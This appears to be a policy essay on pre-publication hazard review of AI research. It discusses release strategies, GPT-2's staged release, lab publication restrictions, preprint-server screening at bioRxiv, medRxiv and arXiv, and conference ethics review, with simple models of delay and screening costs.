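A reviewer of a finished draft can read measurements of how well a method works, which a reviewer of the plan would have had to guess. The draft also shows how much a reader would need to repeat the work. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, call this sufficiency. Papers range from those that contain everything somebody needs to cause harm to those that would still require heavy investment and a good deal of knowledge from elsewhere. The Partnership on AI,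 a consortium of technology companies, academics and civil society groups, recommends in its white paper *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021) that authors state how much computing they used, partly because this indicates what others would need to train a similar model. If the training took a weekend on one rented processor, nearly any interested reader could repeat it.

Shevlane and Dafoe point out that different parts of a release help different people. Scientific insights matter most to skilled teams that could not quite have reached them alone. Code matters more to less skilled people, since experts can rebuild it from the paper. Weights matter most to people who can't afford to train the model. A reviewer therefore has to decide whom to worry about before deciding what to withhold. For example, keeping the weights private may stop a fraudster who has only a laptop, but it won't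 stop a government that can train the model in its own computing centre.

Some hazards are still hard to see in a finished draft, because it covers only what the authors tested. A team that built a protein model for vaccine design, for example, may never have tried it on toxins. The reviewer needs the power to ask for that test, or at least to ask the authors what they think it would show. Experts can also disagree about a complete text, as members of the H5N1 board did over Fouchier's paper.

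### What the authors can still change

Once the draft is finished, the team's remaining choices are all about the release. The table is based largely on the Partnership on AI's list of release strategies.

| Choice | What the team does | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Edit | Removes details that a reader would need to repeat the work | Other researchers can't check the result, and a skilled reader may fill the gap |
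| Delay | Waits for a set date, or for an event such as a working defence | A rival publishes first |
| Withhold code, data or weights | Posts the paper alone | The paper is enough for a well-equipped reader |
| Limit access | Lets vetted people have the files, or runs the model as a controlled service | Vetting takes work, and recipients can pass files on |
| Warn those affected | Tells the people who could prevent the harm before posting | Nobody is in a position to prevent it |
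| Do not publish | Keeps the work private | The benefits are lost, and others may still find the result |

Code can be edited too. The Partnership on AI gives the example of a training program that runs on a single processor, which is much less useful to an attacker than one that anybody can easily scale up to hundreds. But partial release depends on the team judging correctly which parts are safe. In one of the Partnership's hypothetical cases, an organisation publishes the parts it considers harmless, and a student then works out the rest and makes it public.

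Warning people before publication works best when someone is responsible for fixing the problem. In computer security, a researcher who finds a flaw in a program normally tells its maker before telling the public. The Partnership on AI notes that a team with a new way to make realistic fake video has no obvious person to notify, because the weakness lies in human vision. The team could tell researchers who work on detecting fakes, but anyone can claim to be one, and asking around for them reveals that the method exists. A paper on how to break a particular company's model is simpler to handle because the company can fix the model.

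Authors who hold back a paper may lose the credit for it. The Partnership on AI suggests publishing a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the file that doesn't reveal its contents but can later prove that it existed. It also suggests keeping a log of delayed papers that researchers can show to employers. These measures would help in a dispute over who was first, but a junior researcher who needs a published paper this year would still be worse off.

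### GPT-2 and the proposals that followed

OpenAI's release of GPT-2 in 2019 was the first prominent trial of several of these choices. The company published a paper and a small version of the model in February, then released larger versions in stages, ending with the full model eight months after the announcement. It called this "an experiment in responsible disclosure", borrowing a term from computer security.

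Two master's students at Brown University replicated the model and published their version while OpenAI was still withholding its own. They wanted to show that a malicious group could easily do the same, which would make partial publication futile. One of them, Aaron Gokaslan, told Shevlane and Dafoe that delays in disclosing software flaws often last only about a month, and criticised OpenAI for taking several months.

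The students showed that a capable team could rebuild GPT-2 from what OpenAI had already made public. By publishing their version, they also made OpenAI's hold much less effective. Until then, the hold had kept such a model from people who lacked the skill or money to train one. Nobody can tell how much misuse the hold prevented, if any, because we don't know what those people would have done with the model.

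Other developers argued for openness. A team at the University of Washington built Grover, a model designed to write fake news, so that others could study the threat and build defences. The team published the code with the research, but for several months researchers had to email for the larger model's weights, so in practice this release was staged too. Richard Socher, chief scientist at the software company Salesforce, first criticised OpenAI's delay, saying such models were not dangerous. When his own team released one, he said they did carry dangers and researchers needed access to guard against them.

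The Partnership on AI spent two years consulting researchers about these disputes before publishing six recommendations in May 2021. It asked individual researchers to report more in their papers, including possible harms, and to make it normal to discuss those harms. It asked research leaders to review possible harms earlier and to commend people who point them out. It asked conferences and journals to consider how seriously authors had engaged with possible harms, and to set up a separate process to decide whether a paper was too risky to publish.

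The white paper deals mainly with publication, but it presents a late refusal to publish as a last resort. The Partnership on AI argues that journals and conferences should rarely have to withhold a paper if teams reduce the risks in advance. The internal reviews it proposes could be as simple as a regular conversation with a supervisor, and it concedes that they would be less rigorous than review by an institutional review board.

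One of the white paper's rules of thumb seems mistaken for hazard review. It suggests that authors think harder about consequences when their technical contribution is larger, and that a short statement may be enough for a small advance. This saves time on routine papers, but the size of an advance is a poor guide to its danger. The drug-discovery team, for example, used its existing software and public data. The white paper acknowledges in a footnote that a small improvement could push a harmful technology into wide use, but leaves such cases to the separate review process.

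### What researchers thought of pre-publication review

*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* measured support in a survey that ran from 16 September to 13 October 2019, shortly before OpenAI released the full GPT-2. Its organisers emailed 3,030 people with papers accepted at NeurIPS or ICML, another leading machine learning conference, and 524 of them (17%) answered at least part of it.

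Of respondents, 59% agreed that research institutions should practise pre-publication review (20% strongly, 39% somewhat). The survey defined this as a strong norm or policy of discussing the ethical implications of publishing work that has some chance of causing harm. The lead and senior authors had to take part, and the discussion had to last at least an hour and be able to change a real decision, such as whether to leave out part of the research. Respondents were also told to take into account the time researchers would spend on it.

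The authors could meet this fairly loose definition by talking among themselves, with no outsider and no minimum delay, so the 59% had not necessarily agreed to let a security specialist stop their paper.

Among the researchers, 84% said that authors must always share a high-level description of their methods, but only 22% said the same of the trained model. A reviewer who asks a team to keep its trained model private should therefore meet less resistance than one who asks it to cut the methods section.

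The sample leaned towards academics and students. Of the respondents, 80% worked in academia and 33% were doctoral students, compared with 68% and 20% of a random sample of non-respondents. Support was higher among people who knew more about AI safety research or wanted it to have higher priority. If such people were more likely to answer, the survey overstates support in the field. The answers are also seven years old, and researchers have seen far more capable models since.

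### How laboratories review papers now

Laboratories disclose little about how they review their own papers. In 2021 the Partnership on AI found that companies rarely made the details public, so it was often unclear whether or when they considered harm to society. Most of what outsiders know about reviews in 2025 and 2026 comes from employees who spoke to the press.

Google's AI research laboratory, DeepMind, had tightened its rules for publishing research by the spring of 2025. The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) reports that seven current and former scientists told the Financial Times about stricter vetting and more bureaucracy. *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025), which also summarizes the Financial Times investigation, reports that the rules include a six-month embargo on certain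 papers and require several approvals before publication.

These scientists gave commercial reasons. Three former employees said DeepMind was reluctant to release studies that could help competitors or make Gemini, Google's main model, look weaker than its rivals. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* adds that the laboratory also held back work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. DeepMind responded that it was still committed to advancing AI research while balancing strategic and competitive interests.

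A hazard reviewer would probably have handled the work on OpenAI's models differently. If any of the weaknesses were security flaws, the usual course would be to tell OpenAI, allow time for a fix, and then publish. Suppressing the paper without warning OpenAI would leave the flaws unfixed, and someone else could find them.

Meta made a similar change later in 2025. Huang and Weinberg report in *A Meta Change on Publishing Research Causes a Stir* that its Fundamental AI Research laboratory (FAIR) had to put its work through additional review before publication. Some employees thought this limited their scientific freedom, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Yann LeCun reportedly clashed with the company over new publication rules*. Yann LeCun, then Meta's most prominent AI researcher, considered stepping down, partly over the change and partly over a senior appointment. According to heise online's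 *FAIR*, Meta reportedly wanted to keep other companies from benefiting and to have researchers spend more time on products. A Meta spokesperson denied that the company had prevented anyone from publishing.

These accounts rely on unnamed employees, some of whom disliked the changes. They all describe the new reviews as protecting commercial interests, and none mentions a paper that a laboratory held back because readers might use it to cause harm. Such cases may exist, since Google said in 2019 that it reviewed research for potential abuse, but companies have good reason not to publicize them.

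Safety and commercial reasons for holding back a paper can be difficult to separate because both may apply. It helps to ask what would end the hold and who may see the work in the meantime. A safety hold should end when a defence exists or when experts conclude that the risk is small, and the people who could build the defence should hear about the work early. A commercial hold lasts until the advantage has gone, and the work is kept from competitors. DeepMind's fixed six-month hold looks more commercial, although a set period could also give defenders time to prepare if somebody told them what to prepare for. The Partnership on AI had foreseen that a company might protect its intellectual property while claiming to act out of social responsibility.

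A related dispute in October 2026 concerned the outside evaluators that AI companies bring in to test their models. RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль вместо безопасности* ("Control instead of safety"), relaying a Reuters report, says that Anthropic reserves the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators, though the evaluators choose their own methods and conclusions. OpenAI said it does not insist on editing the whole text but usually removes confidential information. OpenAI changed the structure, tone and emphasis of a report on the Hugging Face attack, though the researchers said their main findings remained. More than 200 scientists have signed an open letter demanding full independence for such evaluations. Information that companies regard as trade secrets often overlaps with information about risks, so an edit that removes one may also remove the other.

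Reviews inside companies also cover only a small part of the field. Herald Business' *Over half of AI unicorns have published zero research papers* describes a preprint by John Ioannidis of Stanford and his colleagues on 317 AI companies valued at more than \$1 billion. More than half, 166, had never led a published paper. Together, the 317 companies had a leading role in 950 of the roughly 919,000 AI papers published worldwide in 2025, or about 0.1%. The group includes OpenAI but apparently not large technology companies such as Google and Meta, so the share for all companies must be higher. Still, most authors evidently work elsewhere. And when a company releases a product or model without a paper, there is no draft to review.

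A university could set up the same kind of review for its own staff and students. The Partnership on AI found in 2021 that academia generally had no process for this beyond institutional review boards. An independent author would have to find a willing expert or rely on whatever screening the preprint server does.

### When does publication help defenders more than attackers?

A reviewer who finds a hazard still has to decide whether publishing would make matters worse. Publication can help attackers, but it can also show defenders what to defend against. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that AI researchers borrowed the idea that openness favours defence from computer security, where it is often true, without checking whether the same conditions held in AI.

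Publication helps attackers if they can use the knowledge and would not otherwise have it. The attackers who gain most are skilled enough to apply a paper but not to make the discovery themselves. The value of publication to defenders depends on whether they already knew about the problem, how many of them will now work on it, whether a good defence exists, and how difficult that defence is to deploy everywhere.

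The answers to the defensive questions are favorable for software flaws, because a programmer can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and computers can install it automatically. The answers are unfavorable for physical locks. In 2003 a security researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key, and admitted that there was no simple and fully effective remedy short of giving up master keys. Locksmiths accused him of being irresponsible.

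Shevlane and Dafoe think AI is often closer to the locks, because it can imitate people and exploit how they normally deal with one another. For example, criminals used artificial speech to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone. People find it useful to recognise colleagues by voice, and no patch can make them stop relying on it. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will reduce security on balance in "a significant fraction of cases", and more often than publishing software flaws does, but they do not estimate the fraction.

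This premise holds for fake voices and text, but not for all AI research. Some models now attack software, where patches work best. Sherwood News reports that Anthropic's Mythos model rapidly found thousands of flaws in widely used programs, and that the company restricted the full version to a small group of trusted partners. By Shevlane and Dafoe's reasoning, knowledge of a single flaw should favour defenders, at least once the maker has had time to fix it. But thousands at once could overwhelm the people who write and install the patches. In such a case, giving defenders early access makes more sense than immediate publication or permanent secrecy.

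Biology supports the conclusion more strongly, for a different reason. Shevlane and Dafoe note that some viruses are very hard to vaccinate against, so publishing how to make one may not lead to a defence. A protein-design model could pose a similar problem if people can use it to design a threat faster than others can test a treatment.

Another premise is that automatic detection won't solve the problem. The evidence comes partly from Grover, a model that was good at recognising its own fake articles. When the team removed the articles that the detector caught, the rest were harder to detect unless the detector was trained on many such examples. Grover is only one model, from 2019, but an attacker with a copy of any detector can keep trying until something passes. Detection can also be impractical. For example, catching a cloned voice might require monitoring telephone calls, and false alarms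 would interrupt ordinary conversations.

Shevlane and Dafoe also expect some defenders to need publication less than attackers do, because a company such as Facebook employs many AI researchers who might make the discovery themselves. That is plausible for large platforms, but a hospital or a small bank has no such staff and would benefit more from a finished defensive tool than from a research paper.

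AI agents may have made published research easier for attackers to use since 2020. An attacker with an agent as good at engineering as those Kirgis and colleagues tested needs less skill to turn a paper into a working system, so a detailed methods section may now help people who could not have used it before. This is an inference, because Kirgis and colleagues did not ask their agents to reproduce anything dangerous.

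Shevlane and Dafoe argue persuasively against a general presumption that publishing makes everyone safer. Their argument does not support a presumption of secrecy either, and they deliberately leave out how openness benefits science, the economy and outside scrutiny of laboratories. A reviewer would have to work through the questions for each draft.

### How much time does a delay gain?

A delay is worth less if somebody else is about to publish the same thing. Suppose that a laboratory has finished a paper and that rivals would reach the same result after m days on average. Suppose also that they are equally likely to do so on any day, and that they publish immediately. The chance that no rival has published by day t is then e^(−t/m). Adding up this chance over a hold of d days gives the average time by which the hold delays disclosure:

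expected delay = m(1 − e^(−d/m))

The table shows the result in days for a two-week review, a six-month embargo and a 270-day hold, which is about how long the H5N1 papers took from submission to print. The values of m are illustrative. The Partnership on AI advises authors to ask how soon another group would make their discovery, but nobody seems to have measured the average time for machine learning.

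| Rivals' average time (m) | 14-day hold | 180-day hold | 270-day hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 days | 9.1 | 15.0 | 15.0 |
| 60 days | 12.5 | 57.0 | 59.3 |
| 365 days | 13.7 | 142.1 | 190.8 |

However long the hold, the gain cannot exceed m, the average time by which rivals are behind. If that average is 60 days, the first 14 days of a hold gain about 12.5 days, and the next 256 gain only about 47 more. After two months, another day of holding adds about nine hours to the gain, and after six months it adds little more than an hour. Short holds are therefore efficient in a crowded field, and long ones make sense mainly for results few others could reach.

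A longer hold also raises the authors' risk of losing priority. If a rival would take 60 days on average to publish (m = 60), the chance that the rival publishes first is 21% during a 14-day hold and 95% during a 180-day hold. The Partnership on AI lists the fear of losing priority among the reasons researchers avoid drawing attention to risks in their work. A review that normally takes two weeks would burden them much less than a six-month embargo.

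The assumption of a constant rate is the easiest to fault. Rivals will work harder on a result once they hear it is possible, so a laboratory that announces a discovery but withholds the details, as OpenAI did with GPT-2, may shorten m. The rate may also start near zero if nobody else is working on the problem, and an early delay then gains more than the formula predicts.

The formula also counts only public disclosure. If a rival company makes the discovery and keeps it secret, the hold lasts longer than predicted. If a criminal group makes it and keeps it secret, the harm can begin while the paper is still unpublished. A rival may also publish a weaker version, or the same method without the weights, in which case withholding the rest still has some effect.

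How much a delay in posting helps depends on what defenders can do in that time. Twelve days may be enough for a company to fix a flaw in its own model, but not for anyone to develop a vaccine. If the authors don't tell anyone who could defend against the hazard, even a year's delay may only postpone the harm.

Shevlane and Dafoe would have researchers leave rivals out of the decision and ask what decision they would like the whole field to adopt. If every rival also held its paper for d days, none could publish before the first laboratory's hold ended, so the hold would gain the full d days. With m at 60 in the formula, a 270-day hold would then gain 270 days instead of 59. But a laboratory that waits alone still gains only 59 and will almost certainly lose priority. The advice is therefore better suited to a small group of laboratories that can agree on a common hold, as the 39 influenza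 researchers agreed on their pause, than to a single author deciding whether to post.

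## Could preprint servers do the screening?

Preprint servers could screen papers for hazards, and the main servers for biology and medicine already do. arXiv, where most machine learning papers first appear, has added several checks since 2025, but it designed them to keep out poor or excessive submissions rather than dangerous ones.

Screening by preprint servers would cover many authors whom a laboratory's own draft review misses, including students and independent researchers. Servers could also delay competing papers under the same rule, so that no author loses priority by being the only one to wait.

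### How the three servers compare

In 2022, Smith and Sandbrink compared the published policies of three servers: bioRxiv for biology, medRxiv for medicine, and arXiv, whose subjects include physics, mathematics, computer science and quantitative biology. The table combines their findings with later accounts from people who run the servers.

| Server | Who looks | What they look for | Is hazard a stated ground for refusal? |
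|---|---|---|---|
| bioRxiv | Staff, with outside advisers for doubtful papers | Research articles only, and no dangerous material | Yes, "health or biosecurity risk" |
| medRxiv | Staff and healthcare professionals | The same, plus ethics declarations and clinical trial numbers | Yes, and the policy names dual-use research |
| arXiv | Staff, volunteer moderators and screening software | Relevance, scholarly standard and unchecked AI output | Not in the 2022 comparison |

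All three servers usually post a paper within days. arXiv typically takes one or two working days, though a paper that a moderator puts on hold can wait for weeks.

medRxiv has the most explicit policy. One of its founders said in 2019 that it would "almost certainly not post" studies of pathogens that could cause harm. During the COVID-19 pandemic it began to accept work on the virus, because scientists needed to learn about new variants quickly. bioRxiv's policy mentions biosecurity, but Smith and Sandbrink could not find out what it counted as a risk. They did find several papers there on how to engineer viruses, and concluded that the standard was fairly permissive.

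arXiv's explanation of its moderation did not mention dual use, safety or security. Smith and Sandbrink thought this might be an important gap, and they knew of at least one paper that bioRxiv had turned down over public health concerns and that later appeared on arXiv. One case can't show how often this happens, but it does show that a refusal by one server may only move a paper to another.

### Screening that escalates with risk

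Richard Sever, who co-founded bioRxiv and medRxiv, told the 2025 National Academies workshop that their screening escalates as the risk rises. Sever (2026) describes how this works in *The Story behind the Science*. Both servers have a "do no harm" policy and decline papers that might jeopardise public health measures. They also have a category called "better after peer review", for papers they won't post until other specialists have assessed them. Some years before the pandemic, Sever told the NSABB that dual-use research of concern would fall into this category.

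The pandemic made the category harder to apply. Valda Vinson of *Science* asked what counts as a pathogen of pandemic potential when the pathogen is already causing a pandemic. Many laboratories had also switched to studying the new virus, and some might do dangerous work by accident or out of ignorance. Sever's team discussed the problem with outside experts, and three of them, Marc Lipsitch, Michael Imperiale and the microbiologist Arturo Casadevall, agreed to advise on any paper the staff were unsure about.

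Sever writes that there were few issues in the end. He doesn't say how many papers went to the advisers or how many the servers refused, so we can't tell from his account whether hazardous papers were rare or the staff missed them. His account does show that a server needs only a few specialists on call if its staff can pick out the papers worth asking about.

Sever, a founder of the two servers that already screen for hazards, told the workshop that they need more resources to do it. "We need a process for knowing what is something we should worry about," he said. He agreed with Vinson that risk analysis should start before a paper reaches a preprint server, ideally with funders and researchers.

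The servers also used a much simpler rule during the pandemic. Staff were receiving suspect computational papers predicting that some alternative medicine would work against COVID-19, and they worried that people would rush to buy drugs. They excluded every prediction of a COVID-19 treatment based only on computation. A screener could apply this rule in minutes without judging whether a particular prediction was dangerous, though the rule must have kept out some sound work too. A similar rule for machine learning might require extra review of any paper that releases a model trained on sensitive pathogen data.

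### What arXiv's new rules show

arXiv has shown since October 2025 that a very large server can add conditions for posting, even when many of its users object.

| Start | New condition | What arXiv has to check |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Computer science surveys and position papers need prior peer review | Proof of acceptance by a journal or conference |
| 21 January 2026 | First-time submitters need an endorsement | The support of an established arXiv author in the same field |
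| 11 February 2026 | Papers need a full English version | The language of the text |
| May 2026 | Unchecked AI output can bring a one-year suspension | Invented references or leftover chatbot remarks |
| 1 October 2026 | Each submitter may send two papers a month | The number of submissions |

arXiv's own notice, *Attention Authors* (2025), sets out the first of these conditions. A position paper argues for a view instead of reporting new results, and a survey summarises other people's work. 404 Media quotes arXiv as saying that it was receiving hundreds of review articles a month and that it was enforcing old rules more strictly rather than changing its policy. According to Library Learning Space (2026), the endorsement rule is a response to fraudulent submissions. Before January, an email address from a reputable university or research institution had been enough.

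The language rule was the least popular. Physics Today (2026) reports that its announcement drew more than 45 opposing comments within several weeks, which the administrators called a record. They adopted it anyway because moderators can't judge papers they can't read. arXiv could presumably withstand complaints about hazard screening too, though Sever's experience suggests they would come from both sides. During the pandemic, some people said it was grossly irresponsible for his servers to post any COVID-19 preprints, while others called it censorship to decline even one.

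arXiv's one-year suspension is the closest model for a hazard rule because it involves an accusation, a decision and an appeal. A moderator flags the paper, and the chair of the subject section must independently confirm the evidence before arXiv imposes a penalty (ETV Bharat, 2026). arXiv also uses a detection algorithm to find suspect papers, and readers can report those it misses (CERN Courier, 2026). When they return, some suspended authors must submit peer-reviewed work, typically three papers, before arXiv lifts the restriction.

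But moderators can check all of these conditions against plain facts, such as whether a reference exists or an author has an endorser. arXiv suspends authors only on "incontrovertible evidence", which hazard reviewers will almost never have, as the H5N1 board's split vote suggests. The new rules are good evidence that arXiv can stop papers before they are posted, but weak evidence that its moderators could identify dangerous ones.

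The simpler rules are also hard to enforce. In *Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'* (Times Higher Education, 2026), research integrity experts said the ban might be impossible to police at scale. Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, told CERN Courier that tools for catching AI-written papers don't stay useful for long, because the AI systems improve and users react to arXiv's measures. A tool for spotting hazardous papers might last longer, since most people who write such papers don't know they have anything to hide.

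### How many papers would a server have to read?

arXiv's *Article statistics for 2025* counts 136,823 computer science papers in the year, or about 11,400 a month. The lowest monthly count was 8,432 in January, and the highest was 13,732 in October. These figures leave out papers whose authors filed them mainly under another subject. *Authors and titles for January 2026*, arXiv's listing for that month, shows 10,471 computer science entries.

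The monthly number was probably much higher by the autumn of 2026. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, reports that arXiv received 40,363 submissions across all subjects in September 2026, up from 20,569 in September 2024. The September 2026 submissions generated almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators. The Insider (2026) reports that submissions to arXiv's artificial intelligence category grew more than sixfold in those two years, while submissions to other sections doubled.

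arXiv had 205 moderators in 2023, when about 17,000 papers arrived each month. That was roughly 83 papers per moderator. If the number of moderators hasn't changed, the September 2026 total comes to about 197 each, and most moderators are volunteers with research jobs. Sigurðsson told CERN Courier that the number of papers held for review had risen even faster than the rejection rate, and that these cases put a major strain on staff and volunteers.

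bioRxiv and medRxiv offer a comparison. They posted more than 20,000 COVID-19 papers in a little over a year. To manage this, staff from other projects joined in, people worked seven days a week, former journal editors volunteered as freelancers, and the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative paid for more recruits. arXiv received twice as many papers in a single month.

The larger difficulty is that hazardous papers are rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a server receives 10,000 papers and five of them are hazardous. A first screen flags 80% of the hazardous papers and 2% of the others:

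- correct flags: 0.80 × 5 = 4
- false alarms: 0.02 × 9,995 ≈ 200

Only about one flagged paper in 51 is hazardous, even though the screen is right about 98% of the harmless papers. In general, if p is the share of papers that are hazardous, s the share of hazardous papers that the screen flags, and f the share of harmless papers that it flags, then:

share of flags that are correct = ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

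Here p is 0.0005, s is 0.80 and f is 0.02, so the result is 2.0%. Catching all five hazardous papers would raise it only to 2.4%, while cutting the false-alarm rate from 2% to 0.2% would raise it to 17%. When hazards are this rare, a server should reduce wasted readings by lowering the false-alarm rate first, provided that this doesn't make the screen miss more hazardous papers.

A false-alarm rate of 2% is not especially pessimistic, since the check of NIH research registrations produced one of 1.6%.

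Those 200 false alarms are a problem mainly if the server treats a flag as a refusal. If a specialist spends two hours on each flagged paper, the 204 papers take 408 hours, or about two and a half full-time jobs if the papers arrive over a month. At an assumed \$100 an hour, that comes to \$40,800, or about \$4 for each of the 10,000 submissions. Sever puts the cost of a preprint at about \$10 and a journal article at about \$1,000. Specialist review would therefore be a large cost increase for a server, but preprints would still be far cheaper than journal articles.

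This calculation leaves out the first screen, which would add about 167 hours even at one minute per paper, so a server the size of arXiv would probably need software to do most of that screening. It also assumes that two hours is enough to judge a paper and that the server can find specialists willing to read one harmless paper after another. After 50 harmless papers, a tired reader may approve the next one without checking it carefully.

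### Declarations and shared flags

Smith and Sandbrink propose that authors screen their own papers first. A server could give them a list of criteria, require a declaration that the paper has no dual-use potential, and reject papers without one. For repositories of code and data, Smith and Sandbrink would allow an exception if the authors had taken steps to reduce the risk. Self-screening adds little work for moderators and reaches everyone who posts, but it fails whenever authors haven't noticed the hazard, as the drug-discovery team hadn't before 2020.

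Asking authors specific questions would help. An author may sincerely deny that a protein model has any dual-use potential, but is unlikely to misunderstand a question about whether its training data included viruses that infect people. A server could also ask whether the code and weights are already public, because delaying the paper achieves much less if they are. arXiv could suspend authors for false answers to factual questions, as it does for invented references, without punishing those who misjudged a risk.

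Smith and Sandbrink also suggest that servers share their concerns. If one server flagged a paper, the others would agree not to post it until it had passed suitable peer review. This would have stopped the paper that moved from bioRxiv to arXiv. An agreement among the few large preprint servers would be easier to reach than one among thousands of journals. The people involved also already talk to one another, and Sever recalls many conversations over the years with arXiv's staff about aligning policies and processes.

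A shared list of flagged papers would need careful protection, since it would identify the work that experts consider most dangerous. Peer review may also be the wrong test for returning a paper to the server, because most journals in the survey that Holtcamp describes had no written policy on dual-use manuscripts. A paper could pass peer review without anyone having assessed the hazard.

### Ways round a refusal

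Authors can publish without any of these servers. Smith and Sandbrink list personal websites, news articles and conference talks among the other routes. In machine learning, authors can also put a paper in a code repository and the trained model on a site such as Hugging Face. OpenAI posted its 722 mathematics manuscripts directly to GitHub.

Researchers can also post papers in university repositories. After arXiv stopped accepting computer science surveys and position papers without prior peer review, Stanford's library advertised that Stanford authors could post them in the Stanford Digital Repository and immediately receive a DOI, a permanent identifier that makes a document easier to cite. The library was helping colleagues publish harmless papers, but someone could post a hazardous paper the same way if the repository didn't screen for hazards.

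A refusal would still have some effect. Many machine learning researchers look for new work on arXiv, so a paper posted only on a personal page will probably reach fewer people, at least at first. Authors would also learn from a refusal that somebody considers their paper dangerous, which may persuade well-meaning ones to remove a detail or keep the weights private. A refusal would do little to stop authors who are determined to publish, and a public quarrel over it could draw attention to the paper.

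Authors may be less inclined to go elsewhere if the server offers them an alternative. At Dryad, a research data repository, human curators check every submission for sensitive or private data. Jennifer Gibson told the National Academies workshop that when Dryad declines a submission, its staff refer the authors to repositories with more controlled access. A preprint server could similarly post a paper's general findings and direct the authors to a controlled repository for the rest. Sever favoured this kind of gradual release at the workshop because a server can reveal more later but can't take back what it has posted.

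### A short hold for a few subjects

arXiv could reduce the workload by screening only the subjects where hazards seem most likely, such as biomolecules, genomics and computer security. Suppose that 1,000 of the 10,000 papers in the earlier example belong to these subjects, and that they include four of the five hazardous papers. With the same screen, the server would catch 3.2 hazardous papers on average instead of 4, with about 20 false alarms instead of 200. Two hours on each flagged paper would take about 46 hours instead of 408, which one part-time specialist could manage.

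This largely answers the workload objection if hazards cluster in a few subjects, but nobody seems to have measured whether they do in machine learning. A rule limited to those three subjects would not have covered the drug-discovery exercise, because it concerned toxic chemicals. Authors also choose the category when they submit, so a team could file a protein-design model under machine learning, perhaps for innocent reasons. The server would therefore have to select papers by content as well as category.

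The hold should apply only to papers that the first screen flags. A week would probably be long enough for a specialist to read the paper and question the authors, and papers in a few of arXiv's slower categories already wait longer. If the specialist found no hazard, the server would post the paper with its original submission date, so the authors could still prove when they had finished. If the specialist found one, a week would be enough to ask the authors to withhold the weights or warn the people at risk.

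arXiv's moderators know their research fields, but few are likely to have experience with weapons or cyberattacks. The server would need its own version of the advisers whom bioRxiv and medRxiv recruited, along with money to pay them if three volunteers weren't enough. It is also short of time for the work it already does. Boboris describes the October limit on submissions as a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation tools and procedures. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its editorial advisory council, told The Insider that a fairly small share of authors send many low-quality papers and take up a disproportionate amount of the moderators' time. If the limit works, arXiv could use some of the time it saves to try a hazard hold in one subject and publish how many papers it flagged, how long they waited and how many changed as a result.

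## What can conference review change after a preprint is out?

Once a preprint is public, a conference can't keep its contents from anyone. It can still refuse to endorse the paper, ask the authors to hold back code or data they haven't released, and perhaps influence what they study next. In *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026) traced 446 papers that authors had made public again after a reviewer flagged them for separate ethics review. In 83% of them, the authors had not changed the methods or procedures that concerned the reviewer.

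### How ethics review works in 2026

NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations) publish many of the field's best-known papers, and their reviewers can flag a submission for ethical concerns as well as judge its science. At NeurIPS (2026), flagged papers go to an ethics committee. It sends comments to the authors, the ordinary reviewers and the area chair, who oversees the paper's review. The committee can't reject a paper, but the programme chairs, who run the whole process, can do so on ethical grounds "in extreme cases", however good the science is. ICML has the same arrangement. ICLR asks every reviewer whether the paper may violate its Code of Ethics and, if so, why. The area chair settles any flagged case with the programme chairs and an ethics board.

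| Conference | What authors write about harms | Preprints before or during review | What the conference makes public |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS | Answers to a checklist | Allowed | Accepted papers, and rejected ones if the authors agree |
| ICML | A compulsory impact statement | Allowed | Accepted papers with their original versions, and rejected ones if the authors agree |
| ICLR | An optional ethics statement | Allowed | Every submission, including rejected and withdrawn ones |

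NeurIPS allows preprints so that authors can share their work promptly and prove when they finished it. It tells reviewers not to look for preprints, so that the review stays anonymous. ICLR recommends that reviewers ignore any they see. A reviewer who follows this advice may not know whether a dangerous method is already public, which is one of the first things a hazard reviewer needs to find out.

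Ethics flags also come late. For its 2026 conference, ICLR set a submission deadline of 24 September 2025 and announced decisions 120 days later, on 22 January. Reviewers could report ethics concerns until 26 November, so a preprint posted at the deadline could have had readers for two months before the last flags came in. ICML scheduled 92 days between its deadline and its decisions. An ethics committee can work faster once a paper is flagged. ACL's *Ethics Chair Handbook*, written for a computational linguistics conference, set a 48-hour target for the first look at flagged papers in 2025.

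A reviewer's flag could still help authors who have not posted a preprint if they submitted to NeurIPS or ICML, which keep submissions confidential during review. At ICLR, a paper withdrawn after the submission deadline stays online, so a team that learned from a reviewer that its paper was dangerous could not take it down, even if it had never used arXiv. ICLR kept this rule for its 2027 conference.

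In 2026, ICML began publishing the original version of each accepted paper, with any supplementary code or data, alongside the final one to improve accountability. If a reviewer persuades the authors to remove a dangerous detail, readers can still find it in the original, as they could in a preprint. The instructions contain no exception for hazardous material, though one would be easy to add.

The conferences' ethics rules only partly cover misuse. Under the NeurIPS Code of Ethics, authors should consider whether somebody could use their technology to injure or kill people, and should release models with a high risk of misuse under safeguards, such as conditions that users must accept. The conference does not accept research whose main goal is to make weapons more lethal. ICML's *Research Ethics* lists flag categories that include discrimination, privacy, consent and "inappropriate potential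 applications", but has no separate category for dual use. Authors need not deal comprehensively with speculative uses of general-purpose methods. This exemption is reasonable for most papers, but a reviewer could apply it to a protein model that nobody has yet tried to misuse.

### The early record

In 2020, NeurIPS first required papers to include a statement of their broader impact, good and bad. Reviewers could flag papers, and the organisers sent flagged papers with strong technical reviews to ethics advisers. Prunkl and colleagues report that 13 papers reached the advisers. The conference rejected four and accepted seven on condition that the authors revise the statement or remove problematic datasets. Since all 13 had strong technical reviews, ethics presumably weighed heavily in the four rejections. Nishi and colleagues report that in 2021 NeurIPS rejected one paper on ethical grounds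 and accepted several conditionally.

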